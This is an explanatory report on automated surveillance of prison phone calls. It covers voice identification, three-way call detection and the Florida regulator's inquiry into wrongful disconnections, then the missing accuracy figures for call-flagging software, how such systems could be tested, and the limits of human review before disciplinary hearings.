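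LEO Technologies' marketing pages describe a much broader tool. According to The Next Web, the company invites agencies on its product page to "upload any voice sample" and search for it across all conversations, which it says eliminates manual verification. On another page, *Solving the real challenges facing today's agencies*, which still contains placeholder text, the company offers to identify speakers "even when they don't want to be identified" and lists voice identification across agencies.

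The press release describes checking one voice against one PIN, but the marketing pages offer searches of whole archives, perhaps those of several agencies, which produce more false matches. LEO may mean only that staff no longer have to listen to thousands of calls to find a match, in which case a person could still review the matches. But that review would be difficult, because a false match from a large archive is likely to come from a stranger who sounds very much like the person the investigator is looking for.

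Securus uses scripted enrolment. LEO's software instead builds voice identities continuously from monitored calls, according to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*. It is unclear how the software first connects a voice to a name. If it relies on the PIN, a man whose cellmate regularly takes his phone time could have the cellmate's voice stored under his name. The system would then flag the man whenever he made a call himself.

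Steven Harpe, LEO's chief product officer, said earlier tools for detecting PIN abuse had been "too expensive and too unreliable". He was promoting a competitor to those tools, so his opinion is weak evidence against them. LEO's announcement gives no accuracy figure for the new product.

The Next Web found that LEO has not said whether Verus Voice AI creates or keeps voiceprints of people outside prison. The company also doesn't explain, in the announcement or on the product page, how long it keeps voiceprints, where it stores them or how someone can have one deleted. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, by contrast, has said it wants to recognise the people detainees call.

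Experience in Fort Bend suggests that voiceprints could be difficult to delete. The county jail began taking them in about 2013 from everyone brought in, including people awaiting trial. A voiceprint stayed in the system after release unless a court ordered the record erased, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges. Roderick Glass, the county's chief public defender, wondered whether a sheriff could make a private company destroy a voiceprint. Keeping voiceprints of people who have been released also enlarges the archive, which gives each later search more chances of a false match.

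### How software detects a third caller

Most facilities forbid three-way calls because a prisoner can use them to reach a number that the facility has blocked, such as a witness's or a judge's. On a traditional landline, the person who answered the prisoner's call presses the hook briefly, dials the third person while the prisoner waits, and presses the hook again to join the two calls. Detection software looks for the resulting click, silence or keypad tones.

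Innocent events can sound like a three-way call. Answering call waiting can produce a click and silence, static on a cordless phone can resemble the click, and people sometimes stop talking. Securus Technologies warns customers about all of these in *What are Tips to Avoid Being Disconnected?* and advises them not to use speakerphones or headsets. A mother who puts the phone down to see to a crying child could be disconnected.

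Investigator Pro can also detect some three-way calls, according to Securus's contract with Alachua County. If it does this by detecting a new voice, it will have trouble distinguishing three-way calls from calls in which family members pass the phone around.

Three-way call detection systems have a sensitivity setting. Raising it makes the software cut off more real three-way calls, but also more calls that it mistakes for them. An investigator can review a false match from a voice search before anyone acts on it, but three-way detection usually ends the call at once.

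### The Florida inquiry

In March 2004, a customer complained to the Florida Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, that calls from Miami-Dade's pretrial jail kept cutting off. The prisoner had to call back each time, and every new call carried a surcharge of $2.25, or $1.75 if it was long-distance within the state. The customer put the extra cost at up to $900 over about nine months. AT&T, whose subsidiary TCG ran the jail's phones, offered a $30 credit.

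*Staff Memorandum* (Curry, Kennedy and colleagues, 2008) reports that on September 22, 2004, the commission's staff made four calls from the jail to test lines in their offices. The system cut off all four, although nobody tried to add a third person and the phones had no special calling features. After a second round of tests in October, AT&T acknowledged that the detection software was responsible. Its sensitivity was set so high that it treated the sound of either person breathing as an attempt at a three-way call.

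Emails in the Florida Public Service Commission's *Agenda Conference Item No. 7* (2008), a hearing transcript with exhibits, show how the setting reached that level. The companies expressed it as a percentage, meaning a position on a scale, not an error rate. In October 2003, an employee of T-Netix, the subcontractor that supplied the equipment, passed on a suggestion to raise it to between 30 and 35 percent and warned that complaints about lost calls would increase. The jail started at 25 percent in November and asked for 35 percent about a week later, after a prisoner reached an official's office through a three-way call.

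By late December, the setting at the pretrial jail was 43 percent. An AT&T manager warned that many calls would be "dropped just by breathing" at any higher setting. The jail official replied that 43 percent was "exactly what is needed at this time".

Global Tel*Link, now ViaPath, bought TCG in June 2005. It reported that the software had cut off 324,427 calls from the pretrial jail in two years, or 17 percent of the total. A patent that the staff consulted estimated that 10 percent of prison calls involve three-way attempts. If that rate held in Miami and the software caught every attempt, about 134,000 of the disconnections were wrong, or two in five. If it missed some attempts, even more were wrong. This is a very rough calculation, and Global's lawyers argued that Miami was far from typical.

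For years, the companies told the staff that detailed call records no longer existed. Then a staff member saw that Securus, T-Netix's parent company, was advertising its record-keeping on its website, and phoned to ask. Records existed for about 14 million calls from 2001 to 2007. The staff found 3,145,225 calls that lasted 25 minutes or less and were followed within ten minutes by another call from the same prisoner to the same number. At $2 each, the possible overcharge was $6,290,450. Using a limit shorter than ten minutes gave smaller totals.

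| Estimate or offer | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| TCG's first offer of refunds | 2000–2007 | $175,000 |
| Global's estimate of extra revenue, pretrial jail only | September 2003–December 2005 | $847,926 |
| Staff estimate, call back within 2 minutes | 2001–2007 | $3,688,950 |
| Staff estimate, call back within 5 minutes | 2001–2007 | $5,535,724 |
| Staff estimate, call back within 10 minutes | 2001–2007 | $6,290,450 |

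The staff recommended refunds of up to $6,290,450, plus interest, and a penalty of $1,266,000.

### The company's answer and the settlement

Global's lawyers told the commission in September 2008 that the jail had ordered every increase to stop fraud and harassment. The emails mostly support this, although the jail had told the commission's staff that AT&T asked for the higher setting. The companies and the jail knew innocent calls would be affected, and neither paid for the mistakes. The company collected the surcharges, and its lawyer said the jail shared in the revenue. Rick Moses, a member of the commission's staff, said much of the fraud reported in the news involved call forwarding, which the software couldn't detect at any setting.

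The lawyers also pointed out that the commission had received fewer than 50 complaints in seven years, which seemed far too few if three million calls had been wrongly cut. That is a reasonable objection to the staff's figure, but weak evidence that the system worked. A relative who hears a recording about forbidden calling features may not complain because she thinks she did something wrong, and the first customer who did complain was offered $30. One of the lawyers said nobody had complained in the previous two years, but Moses had complaints from as recently as the month before.

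Their best argument was that the records could not show which disconnections were mistakes. A prisoner might call back because the software had cut him off, because he had hung up in anger, or because he wanted more than the 30 minutes allowed. So the $6.29 million is best treated as an upper estimate. The test calls and AT&T's explanation leave little doubt that the software wrongly cut off many calls, but nobody established how many.

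The commissioners told the two sides to negotiate. In the Florida Public Service Commission's *Order Accepting Settlement Offer* (2009), they accepted $1.25 million, about a fifth of the refund the staff had recommended. TCG admitted no violation and agreed to 18 months of monitoring on confidential terms. It had already replaced the software, in May 2007 according to a staff member at the hearing, or in March 2008 according to the order.

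The final discussion took three minutes, according to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Agenda Conference Item No. 11* (2009), and one commissioner said the deal "benefits all of the stakeholders". The whole payment went into the state's general fund. Prison Phone Justice's *Third-Party Calling Disconnects at Jail Net $1.25 Million Settlement; Customers Get Nothing* noted that the families who had paid the surcharges got nothing. The staff had concluded that finding all of the families would be impractical and expensive.

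### Why the regulator could find the error

The staff controlled both ends of the test calls and knew that nobody had attempted a three-way call, so they could prove that every disconnection was a software error. State law also gave the commission access to company records, and one of its rules generally required prison calls to stay connected for at least ten minutes. Customers could easily notice the errors too, because they heard each call end and then saw the extra charges on their bills.

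Someone whom a voice search wrongly identifies receives no notice or bill, and his lawyer may not know that the search took place. Fort Bend's public defenders did not learn until 2019 that the jail was collecting voiceprints, about six years after it started.

Test calls also have limits. The commission's staff needed permission to enter the jail, so the company knew when they were coming. Before one visit in 2005, someone emailed a request to keep the setting at or below 30 percent. Global's lawyer said that 30 percent or below was the agreed level, and that the software sometimes raised the setting on its own. A test that December suggested the company had fixed the problem, but the call records later showed no appreciable improvement.

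A few test calls also can't show how common an error is. In July 2007, the staff made 25 test calls on what turned out to be the new software, which cut off only the calls where they attempted a three-way call or pressed a key. But a system that wrongly cut off 11 percent of calls would still handle 25 calls without a mistake about one time in 20.

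## What is known about accuracy, and how it could be tested

No vendor or agency appears to have published a false positive rate, a sensitivity or a precision for software that flags prison calls by their content. LeoTech's *Verus AI*, the product page for its current system, promises "accurate text" and investigations that move ten times faster, but gives no error rate for the text or the flags. *The Verus Platform* (Coulter, 2026), an article that LEO sponsored, reports that early adopters became more efficient, but not how many flags they received or how many were wrong. Pullen, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, has called for studies of the accuracy of LeoTech's and Securus's tools. The public evidence consists of a few counts of successes, some individual cases and a survey of six users.

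### Calls monitored and reports written

Suffolk County's count of 96 reports is still the fullest record. LEO Technologies has published three similar figures, two in *Verus Featured in Sheriff & Deputy Magazine* (2022), a page of press releases, and one in its current marketing.

| Place and period | Calls | Successes counted | Calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffolk County, April 2019–May 2020 | Over 2.5 million | 96 "actionable intelligence reports" | About 26,000 |
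| Georgia prisons, 30-day trial, 2020 | 260,662 | 33 incidents flagged for investigation | About 7,900 |
| LEO, March 2020–April 2021 | Over 7.5 million | 1,612 calls with "actionable evidence" | About 4,650 |
| LEO, total as of 2026 | Over 1 billion | Over 33,000 "notable incidents" | About 30,000 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than six. The software may have gotten worse, newer customers may have quieter prisons, or LEO may count incidents more strictly than calls, since one incident can involve many calls. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because it defines none of these terms.

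None of the ratios is a precision or a sensitivity, because each compares successes with all calls monitored. Very different systems can therefore produce the same ratio. The two invented systems below would both match Suffolk's ratio, each with 96 reports about 96 truly concerning calls.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls monitored | 2,500,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Calls flagged | 120 | 24,000 |
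| Truly concerning calls | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct reports | 96 | 96 |
| Precision | 80% | 0.4% |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 9.6% |

System A would be very useful, while System B would send investigators 250 calls for each useful one and miss nine in ten concerning calls. Suffolk's published figures don't show which system it had, because they omit how many calls were flagged, how many concerning calls were missed, and what the reports led to.

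Stephanie Krent of the Knight First Amendment Institute told Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski that it was unclear whether 96 reports justified monitoring several million calls. The ratio of reports to calls isn't enough to decide this, because a low yield might be acceptable if one report prevented a murder, and a much higher yield might not be if most reports concerned unemployment benefits.

### A survey of six users

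The most recent figures come from Utah, where the prison department tried Verus for 90 days at no charge. Utah Department of Corrections' *IRIS Center* (2025) reports an accuracy score of 9.0 out of 10, the average from a survey of six staff members that covered alerts and transcripts together. Investigators can judge whether the flags they opened were useful, but not how many calls the system should have flagged and didn't.

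Five of the six users said that Verus had helped prevent or interrupt more than 30 security incidents. In its executive summary, the department stated without qualification that the system had prevented over 30 incidents. All six users also said they found between six and ten actionable leads a day. Over the pilot, the total would be 540 to 900 if they were all describing the same leads, or 3,240 to 5,400 if each found different ones. The department doesn't give the number of calls or flags, so even a ratio like Suffolk's can't be calculated.

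Utah also describes two cases. In the first week, investigators used the platform to help intervene when a prisoner threatened suicide. Later, calls and other intelligence pointed to a man in hiding after the fatal shooting of a teenager, and local police arrested him. These cases show that the software can find important calls, but a system with a very high error rate could also produce them, because even a search for a single well-chosen word will sometimes find an important call if there are enough calls to search.

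### One million calls

Suppose a system monitors one million calls, of which 100 are truly concerning. That base rate, one in 10,000, is a guess, but it falls within the range of LEO's and Suffolk's yields, about 33 to 215 successes per million calls. The real rate would be higher if the systems miss many concerning calls, and lower if many of the reported successes are mistaken.

Now give the system a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, which sounds very good.

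- True flags: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False flags: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Precision: 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

More than 99 in 100 flags are false. For half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the system could wrongly flag only 90 of the 999,900 harmless calls. That is a false positive rate of about 0.009 percent, or roughly one in 11,000.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on detecting deepfake scams, recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates and stating the rate assumed, because the true rate is rarely known. That approach would suit prison calls well. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, precision would be 8.3 percent if one call in 1,000 were concerning and 47.6 percent if one in 100 were.

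Supporters of monitoring can reasonably reply that one prevented death may well justify a great many reviews. Bill Partridge, the Alabama police chief who considers suicide prevention the tool's most valuable use, told Francescani that it convinced him in its first week. In the example, an officer who picked calls at random would have to hear about 10,000 to find a concerning one, while an officer who reviewed only flagged calls would have to hear about 112. At ten minutes a call, flagging cuts the listening time from nearly 1,700 hours to about 19.

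The argument holds as long as a false flag takes only the reviewer's time and doesn't lead to isolation or a disciplinary case. It also depends on how many reviews it takes to find one real case, since 112 may be acceptable when 11,000 is not. Low precision may be acceptable for flagging talk of suicide but not for flagging suspected gang membership, so an agency needs separate figures for each purpose.

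### Why missed calls stay invisible

Staff normally check the calls that the system flags. If they keep records, they learn which flags were false alarms, but they learn nothing about the calls it didn't flag. In the example, the system missed ten of the 100 concerning calls. If it had missed 70, the agency's files would list fewer successes but would still show no missed calls.

Occasionally an event prompts people to search recorded calls again. On New Year's Day 2025, Shamsud-Din Jabbar drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed at least 14 people. LEO's staff began searching their archive that day, according to Thomson Reuters' *Unmasking terrorism*, a case study that promotes CLEAR, a database for tracing people. They compared 97 phone numbers with more than 544 million calls and found seven calls that a prisoner in Texas had made to Jabbar. In those calls,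 Jabbar talked about his conversion to Islam and when and why he had become radicalised.

The case study treats this as a success, and the calls helped investigators confirm Jabbar's motive. It doesn't give the dates of the calls or report whether Verus flagged any of them at the time. Even if Verus flagged none, that may not count as a miss, because a man who describes how his views changed has not announced an attack, and a system that flagged every such conversation would flag a lot of harmless religious talk. The calls came to light only because of the attack, and without it nobody would have had a reason to ask whether the system should have flagged them.

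Agencies could routinely do this kind of review. After each suicide attempt, overdose or seized parcel, a reviewer could pull the person's calls from the previous two weeks and record whether they contained a warning and whether the system flagged it. Suppose a prison system had 40 suicide attempts in a year, 25 of the people had spoken of suicide on the phone, and the software had flagged 15 of those 25. Its sensitivity for that group would be 60 percent. This is far more informative than LEO's count of 88 suicide prevention incidents, which doesn't show how many warnings the software missed. A reviewer who knows what happened next is likely to hear warnings in harmless remarks, so the calls should be mixed with those of other prisoners. This method also can't find plots that nobody ever discovered.

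### Language models at low false positive rates

Recent tests of language models on other kinds of text suggest that these worries apply to language models as well as to keyword lists.

In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues trained a small version of Meta's Llama model to label chatbot messages safe or unsafe after writing out its reasoning. Across nine sets of test messages, it was right an average of 80.6 percent of the time, caught 76.9 percent of the unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 15.3 percent of the safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold for flagging until the model flagged no more than 1 percent of safe messages, it caught only 13.8 percent of the unsafe ones.

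In the million-call example, the first setting would produce about 153,000 false flags. The stricter setting would produce about 10,000 but catch only 14 of the 100 concerning calls. Even a 1 percent false positive rate is about 110 times the rate at which half the flags would be right.

Reasoning was part of the problem, since the same kind of classifier caught 40 percent of unsafe messages at the 1 percent limit when it answered without reasoning. As the model reasoned, it tended to become nearly certain, even when it was wrong. It initially gave one harmless message a 9 percent probability of being unsafe, then raised that to 99 percent by the end of its reasoning. No threshold can separate mistakes like that from correct answers. Asking models to state their confidence worked even worse, and on several test sets it caught no unsafe messages at the 1 percent limit. Combining the scores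 produced with and without reasoning recovered much of what each did well.

Language models can also mistake play for violence. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models on people's conversations with an AI companion, and some classed harmless role-play as physical aggression. The worst, Mistral-medium-3, wrongly flagged 417 of 465 safe conversations. It was an outlier, but an agency that doesn't know which model its vendor uses can't rule out a similar error rate.

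Neither test used phone calls, and Chegini and colleagues' models are much weaker than the best now available, so a newer model might do far better. The results are still worrying because a respectable average accuracy hid a collapse in performance at low false positive rates, the only rates at which a prison system could be useful.

### What a real test would need

The closest precedent for such a test comes from mental health. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) checked how well a language model spotted suicide risk and self-harm in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a therapy chatbot. Clinicians read a random 600 of the conversations without knowing which ones the model had flagged. They found six that mentioned suicide or self-harm. The model had flagged all six, along with five harmless ones, for a precision of 54.5 percent.

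Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash, but they published the figures that prison vendors leave out, including the uncertainty. Six out of six is compatible with a true sensitivity of 54 to 100 percent. The precision depends heavily on the base rate, which was one conversation in 100. At one in 10,000, the same model would have a precision of about 1.2 percent even if it missed nothing.

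For a prison system with a million calls a year, a test might look like this.

| Calls | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Every call, from the system's log | 1,000,000 | Share flagged, by jail and language |
| Flagged calls, chosen at random | 1,000 | Precision |
| Unflagged calls, weighted by score | 3,000 | Misses among calls that came close to a flag |
| Planted concerning calls | 200 per dialect or language | Sensitivity |
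| Planted harmless calls | 200 per dialect or language | False flags on jokes, songs and quotations |

If the calls average ten minutes, two people listening separately to the 4,000 real calls would need a combined 1,300 hours or so, which is roughly eight months of work for one person. Before they start, the agency has to write a definition of "concerning" based on what callers say, not what they may intend.

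Flagged calls are easier to test than unflagged ones. If nine in a sample of 1,000 flagged calls turn out to be truly concerning, the estimated precision is 0.9 percent, and the true figure probably lies between 0.4 and 1.7 percent.

Reviewers can look for misses by listening to a random sample of unflagged calls. If a share *p* of unflagged calls are misses, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if reviewers listen to 3,000 unflagged calls and find no misses, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 1,000 per million calls. A system with 90 true flags per million calls could then have a sensitivity as low as 8 percent.

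If 100 calls in a million are concerning and the system catches none of them, a random sample of 3,000 calls will still contain none of them about three times in four, so a useless product would usually pass. To show that there are fewer than ten misses per million, reviewers would have to listen to 300,000 calls, which would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes per call.

Sampling more heavily from suspicious calls makes it easier to estimate how many the system misses. Suppose it misses 100 calls, and 80 of these are among the 20,000 that scored just below the threshold. If reviewers listened to 2,000 of those 20,000 and 1,000 of the rest, they would expect to find about eight misses in the first group. They heard one in ten of the calls in that group, so they would multiply by ten and estimate 80 misses there. In a simple random sample of 3,000 calls, they would expect to find only 0.3 misses.

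Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest samples posts every day, weighted by a risk score, to estimate how many views go to posts that break its rules. Every post has some chance of selection, however low its score. For the same amount of labelling, the weighting found 6 to 11 times as many violations in three policy areas. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) found, in a simulation of a central bank searching its interview notes for the topic of wages, that sampling evenly across score bands made estimates of sensitivity more than twice as consistent as simple random sampling did.

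If a test set has a higher share of suspicious calls than the full set of calls, the results have to be weighted to correct for it. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, a program that flags everything has a precision of 33.3 percent on a test set with one illicit transaction for every two legitimate ones, but 0.123 percent on the full data. A vendor who demonstrates a product to a sheriff on hand-picked calls could unintentionally overstate its precision by a similar factor.

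Weighting also has a limit. In the example, the other 980,000 calls contain 20 misses. Reviewers who hear 1,000 of those calls will almost certainly find none, a result that would still be consistent with as many as about 2,900 misses. Finding one would add 980 to the estimate. In Dobi and colleagues' simulations, very aggressive weighting made the estimates nearly three times as uncertain as moderate weighting did. Taking the sampling score from a different program would also help, because the system under test will give low scores to the calls it can't interpret.

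**Planted calls.** To test those blind spots, the agency needs calls whose content it already knows. Consenting actors could call each other on the jail's own phones, with the usual background noise, using scripts based on closed cases. If the system flags 180 of 200 calls that should be flagged, its estimated sensitivity on such calls is 90 percent, and the true figure is probably between 85 and 94 percent. Harmless scripts are equally important and could include someone rapping a violent verse, repeating another prisoner's threat or complaining about a draughty window.

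Planted calls should be spread over ordinary weeks and come without notice to the company, unlike the Florida regulator's test calls. They should use dummy accounts so that no real prisoner is blamed. Someone outside the monitoring unit should hold the list of planted calls and stop any response to them. If the system also scores callers' records, the dummy accounts would need invented records.

Planted calls measure how well a system catches what scriptwriters think of. Real callers may or may not be more guarded. According to LeoTech, James Sexton, LEO's chief operating officer, told *Sheriff & Deputy* magazine that 95 percent of prisoners' conversations are "very clear", with no innuendo. He gave no source. If he is right, scripts in plain language are realistic, and a cheap keyword search should do well on them.

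The people who judge real calls shouldn't know which ones the system flagged, because they would tend to agree with it. They should understand the caller's dialect and hear the recording before they see any transcript. When two reviewers disagree, a third can decide. In Stamatis and colleagues' wider review of Ash conversations, two psychologists agreed on 332 of 343. Agreement on prison calls might be much lower. That would be a finding in itself, because software can't be accurate about a question that reviewers answer inconsistently.

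**Dialect and language.** An agency can estimate the false positive rate without listening to any calls. When concerning calls are very rare, nearly every call is harmless, so the share of calls flagged is almost the same as the false positive rate. In the million-call example, the system flags 1.009 percent of calls and the false positive rate is 1 percent. If the system flags 2.3 percent of calls in one group and 4.5 percent in another, a difference in crime can't explain the gap when concerning calls are about as rare as in that example. About 1,100 calls from each group would usually be enough to detect a gap of that size. The agency would also need to know each caller's language or dialect. The call log may identify Spanish but won't identify African American English, so callers would have to volunteer the information or reviewers would have to judge it from a sample of calls.

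Testing whether sensitivity differs by dialect requires planted calls, in which speakers of each dialect act out the same scenarios in their own words. With 200 calls per group, a test would detect a drop in sensitivity from 90 percent in one group to 80 percent in another about four times in five.

The Utah Department of Corrections compared Verus with staff listening to calls, a baseline that almost any software would beat. A fairer comparison would be with a plain keyword list run on the same transcripts and set to flag the same number of calls. Reviewers would need to hear only a sample of the calls on which the two disagree. If 90 of the language model's 10,000 flagged calls are concerning, and 80 of the keyword list's are, the agency can decide whether ten more are worth the price and the extra opacity. Vendors say that software that understands context does much better than a keyword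 list. They may be right, and this comparison would be an easy way to show it.

LeoTech's *The intelligence platform built for public safety* describes the product moving from keyword search to link analysis, then to "semantic" and finally "agentic" AI. The yields from Suffolk and Georgia therefore came from a system that has since changed a great deal, and a test done today would go out of date in the same way. Pinterest fixes the version of its labelling model where it can and checks every new version against expert-labelled examples, because sensitivity varied by ten percentage points or more between models. A prison agency could save its planted recordings and run them again after each update, at almost no cost. It would have to hide them from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the system to pass, and replace some each year as slang changes.

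### Listening to calls nobody flagged

A test like this burdens callers rather than vendors. To find out what the system misses, strangers must listen to thousands of calls that nobody had reason to suspect, between people who may be talking about a divorce or a dying parent. It would be perverse to protect callers from bad software by having more people listen to them.

The test would use relatively few private calls. The 3,000 unflagged calls are 0.3 percent of the million, and LEO Technologies says that people review under 3 percent of calls. Much of the test needs no private calls, since the flag rates come from logs and the sensitivity figures from actors.

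One way to test the software is to use calls from prisoners who consent. Stamatis and colleagues used only conversations from people who had agreed to share them for research, and they warn that such people may differ from other users. In a prison, anyone planning a crime would refuse, so volunteers' calls could not be used to measure how often the software misses real plans. They could still help to measure false flags. The prisoners' relatives would also have to agree, and a jail that offered free minutes in return for consent would be putting pressure on people who can hardly afford to phone home.

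Where consent can't work, the agency can restrict what happens to the calls. Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement, never to remove a post or punish a user, and limits how long it keeps the samples. A prison test could do the same. Reviewers would work for a university or an inspector rather than the jail, hear recordings without names or account numbers, skip anything that sounds like a lawyer's call, and delete their copies once the figures were final. These rules would limit the harm from the test but would not end the monitoring, because the system would still hold the original recordings.

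A reviewer might hear someone planning a murder, and staying silent would be indefensible. But if reviewers reported every crime they heard, the test would become another form of surveillance, and people would be right to oppose it. The best compromise seems to be a written rule, agreed before the first call is played, that reviewers keep what they hear confidential unless there is an immediate danger to life.

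Software could also screen the sample first, so that people listen to fewer calls, but Dobi and colleagues show why its results can't be treated as final. When one item in 1,000 is a violation, a labelling model that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless items will produce about as many false positives as true ones. At one in 10,000, about ten in every eleven flags would be false. People would have to check every call the model flagged. They would also have to listen to some of the calls it didn't flag, because its misses would be as hard to see as the original system's.

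## Human review and the chance to contest a flag

Vendors respond to concerns about error by pointing out that a person checks what the software flags. Correctional News reported this about LEO Technologies' voice-matching tool, and Scripps News reported it about the Securus model. This is a good answer if reviewers catch most of the mistakes and the person flagged can expose the rest. Much of the evidence on both points is indirect, because very little of it comes from prison calls flagged by software.

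### Who reviews, and what they see

The reviewer is often a vendor's employee. According to Securus Technologies' *Guarded Exchange*, the company's analysts use software to pick out "high-value calls" and write reports that an agency can follow up with corrective action or prosecution. The company advertises that this saves agencies the cost of dedicated staff. GTL (2018), now ViaPath, also credited its intelligence analysts with helping prisons reduce contraband. At LEO, the embedded investigators who choose the keywords also judge the matches.

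*Prosecution Support* (Kozlowski, 2020) describes the Securus service at a jail of about 340 people in Carter County, Tennessee. The software identified calls with a "high probability of suspicious activity" from keywords, changes in tone of voice and other signs. Analysts monitored the calls and reported to jail staff. James Parrish, the chief deputy, said the jail didn't have the staff to listen to calls all day.

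Reviewers may not start with the recording. LeoTech lists "human-in-the-loop" as a feature of Verus, and also says it can summarise hours of calls in seconds. Staff who receive a voice alert can also compare it with the person's history in the facility. This may help them dismiss a mistake, but it will also make a man with an old smuggling offence look guilty before anyone has listened to the call.

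LEO's statement that people review under 3 percent of calls doesn't show how often they play the recording. A promise of human review can be much more specific. Recidiviz, a non-profit that builds software for prison and parole agencies, has a tool that transcribes face-to-face meetings. According to Recidiviz's *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, people check all of the tool's output in the first two phases of a launch and 10 percent, including everything flagged, in the third.

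Reviewers also have reasons to pass flagged calls on. The Kentucky Department of Corrections' *Contract for Inmate Communications* (2020) required analysts at Securus Technologies to report high-priority intelligence the same day and low-priority intelligence within two business days. Securus listed 318 suspicious activity reports among its achievements in a bid to keep its contract in Sedgwick County, Kansas. A call that an analyst correctly dismissed adds nothing to that total. Analysts may also be blamed for a death if they dismiss a real threat, but they probably won't hear any more about a joke they reported. This last point is an inference. An agency could reduce the pressure to report by counting correct dismissals too.

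Reviewers would have to be extremely accurate to make up for a high rate of false flags. In the earlier example of one million calls, the system raised 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones. The figures in the table apply if reviewers forward 81 of the 90 true flags.

| Share of false flags that reviewers dismiss | False reports | True reports | Share of reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 81 | 93% |
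| 99% | 100 | 81 | 55% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 81 | 11% |

Listening to every flagged call at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours. Reading summaries at one minute each would take under 170 hours, so an agency with few staff will be tempted to rely on them. If the system ranks its flags and staff review them in that order until their shift ends, some flags will get no review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, makes the related point that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are.

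### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A suggested transcript can change what people hear. *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) tested this with four seconds of heavy breathing from David Bain's 1994 emergency call in New Zealand. Bain had reported finding his family murdered, and a jury convicted him of killing them. Years later, as police prepared for a retrial, an officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in the breathing. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that the officer was wrong.

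Fifty students listened to the passage as often as they liked, and at first none heard the phrase "I shot the prick." After the researchers told them that some people thought they heard it, about half accepted it, most with some confidence. Suggesting a more plausible phrase first didn't prevent this. In one group of 25, 84 percent accepted the suggestion "I can't breathe," but about half the group then accepted "I shot the prick." The number of students who heard no words fell from 19 to 6 over the experiment.

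Most prison calls are much clearer than the heavy breathing in the experiment, and the researchers asked only whether the caller "might have said" the words, so the results can't show how often a reviewer will mishear a call. But the students had advantages over a reviewer who opens a flagged call already knowing which word to expect, because they first heard the passage without a transcript and knew nothing about the murders.

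Reviewers miss errors on clear recordings too. In a 2026 pilot by Harrington and Tompkinson, summarised by Harrington and colleagues, people checked machine transcripts of interviews with favourable audio. Fewer than half of the participants corrected the wrong place names and pronouns, the words that show where something happened and who was involved. Harrington and colleagues don't give the number of participants, so the result is only a rough guide. They had similar trouble themselves, and report that extensive phonetic training didn't necessarily protect them from hearing what the transcript suggested.

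Checking a transcript against the audio is also slow. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) discusses an AI transcription tool that Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, tried and then stopped using. The paper warns that officers are unlikely to correct the tool's mistakes from memory, and that transcripts run to about a page per minute, which makes automatic summaries seem inevitable. A prison reviewer has no memory of the conversation and can check the transcript only against the recording.

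Relying too heavily on transcripts is one case of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis. People act on a system's bad advice and overlook problems that it fails to flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so figures from medicine may not apply to a jail.

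One study of police reports is more encouraging. According to the ACLU, researchers gave 92 senior officers 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with an AI product called Draft One. The officers couldn't tell which reports were AI-assisted, but they rated those reports as significantly less accurate. Experienced readers may therefore notice when something is wrong with an AI-assisted report. However, rating a whole report is easier than finding one false pronoun in it, and these officers couldn't defer to the AI because they didn't know which reports it had helped draft.

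Reviewers would probably do better if they listened to the call before reading the transcript. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that interfaces designed to make people think for themselves reduced over-reliance on AI, although people liked them less. A monitoring system could hide the transcript, keyword and score until the reviewer had played the passage and typed what they heard. This would slow reviewers down, and vendors use speed as a selling point, but staff would need to do it only for flags they intend to act on.

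### From a flag to a disciplinary hearing

If a reviewer concludes that a prisoner was arranging a drug delivery, an investigator writes a conduct report and a hearing officer decides whether the prisoner broke the rules. The penalty may include loss of *good-time credit*, which is time off a sentence for good behaviour. Because losing it can keep a prisoner inside for longer, the Constitution requires a minimum procedure, most of which the Supreme Court set out in *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974):

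- written notice of the charge at least 24 hours before the hearing
- a limited chance to call witnesses and present evidence, where this doesn't endanger safety or other correctional goals
- an impartial decision-maker
- a written statement of the evidence and the reasons for the decision
- help from someone other than a lawyer if the prisoner is illiterate or the issues are complex

The prisoner has no constitutional right to a lawyer or to cross-examine witnesses. If he loses and goes to federal court, the judge applies the *some-evidence standard* from *Superintendent v. Hill* (1985), under which the finding stands if any evidence in the record could support it. The judge may not weigh that evidence against the prisoner's own. This standard governs the court's review, and the hearing officer may apply a stricter one.

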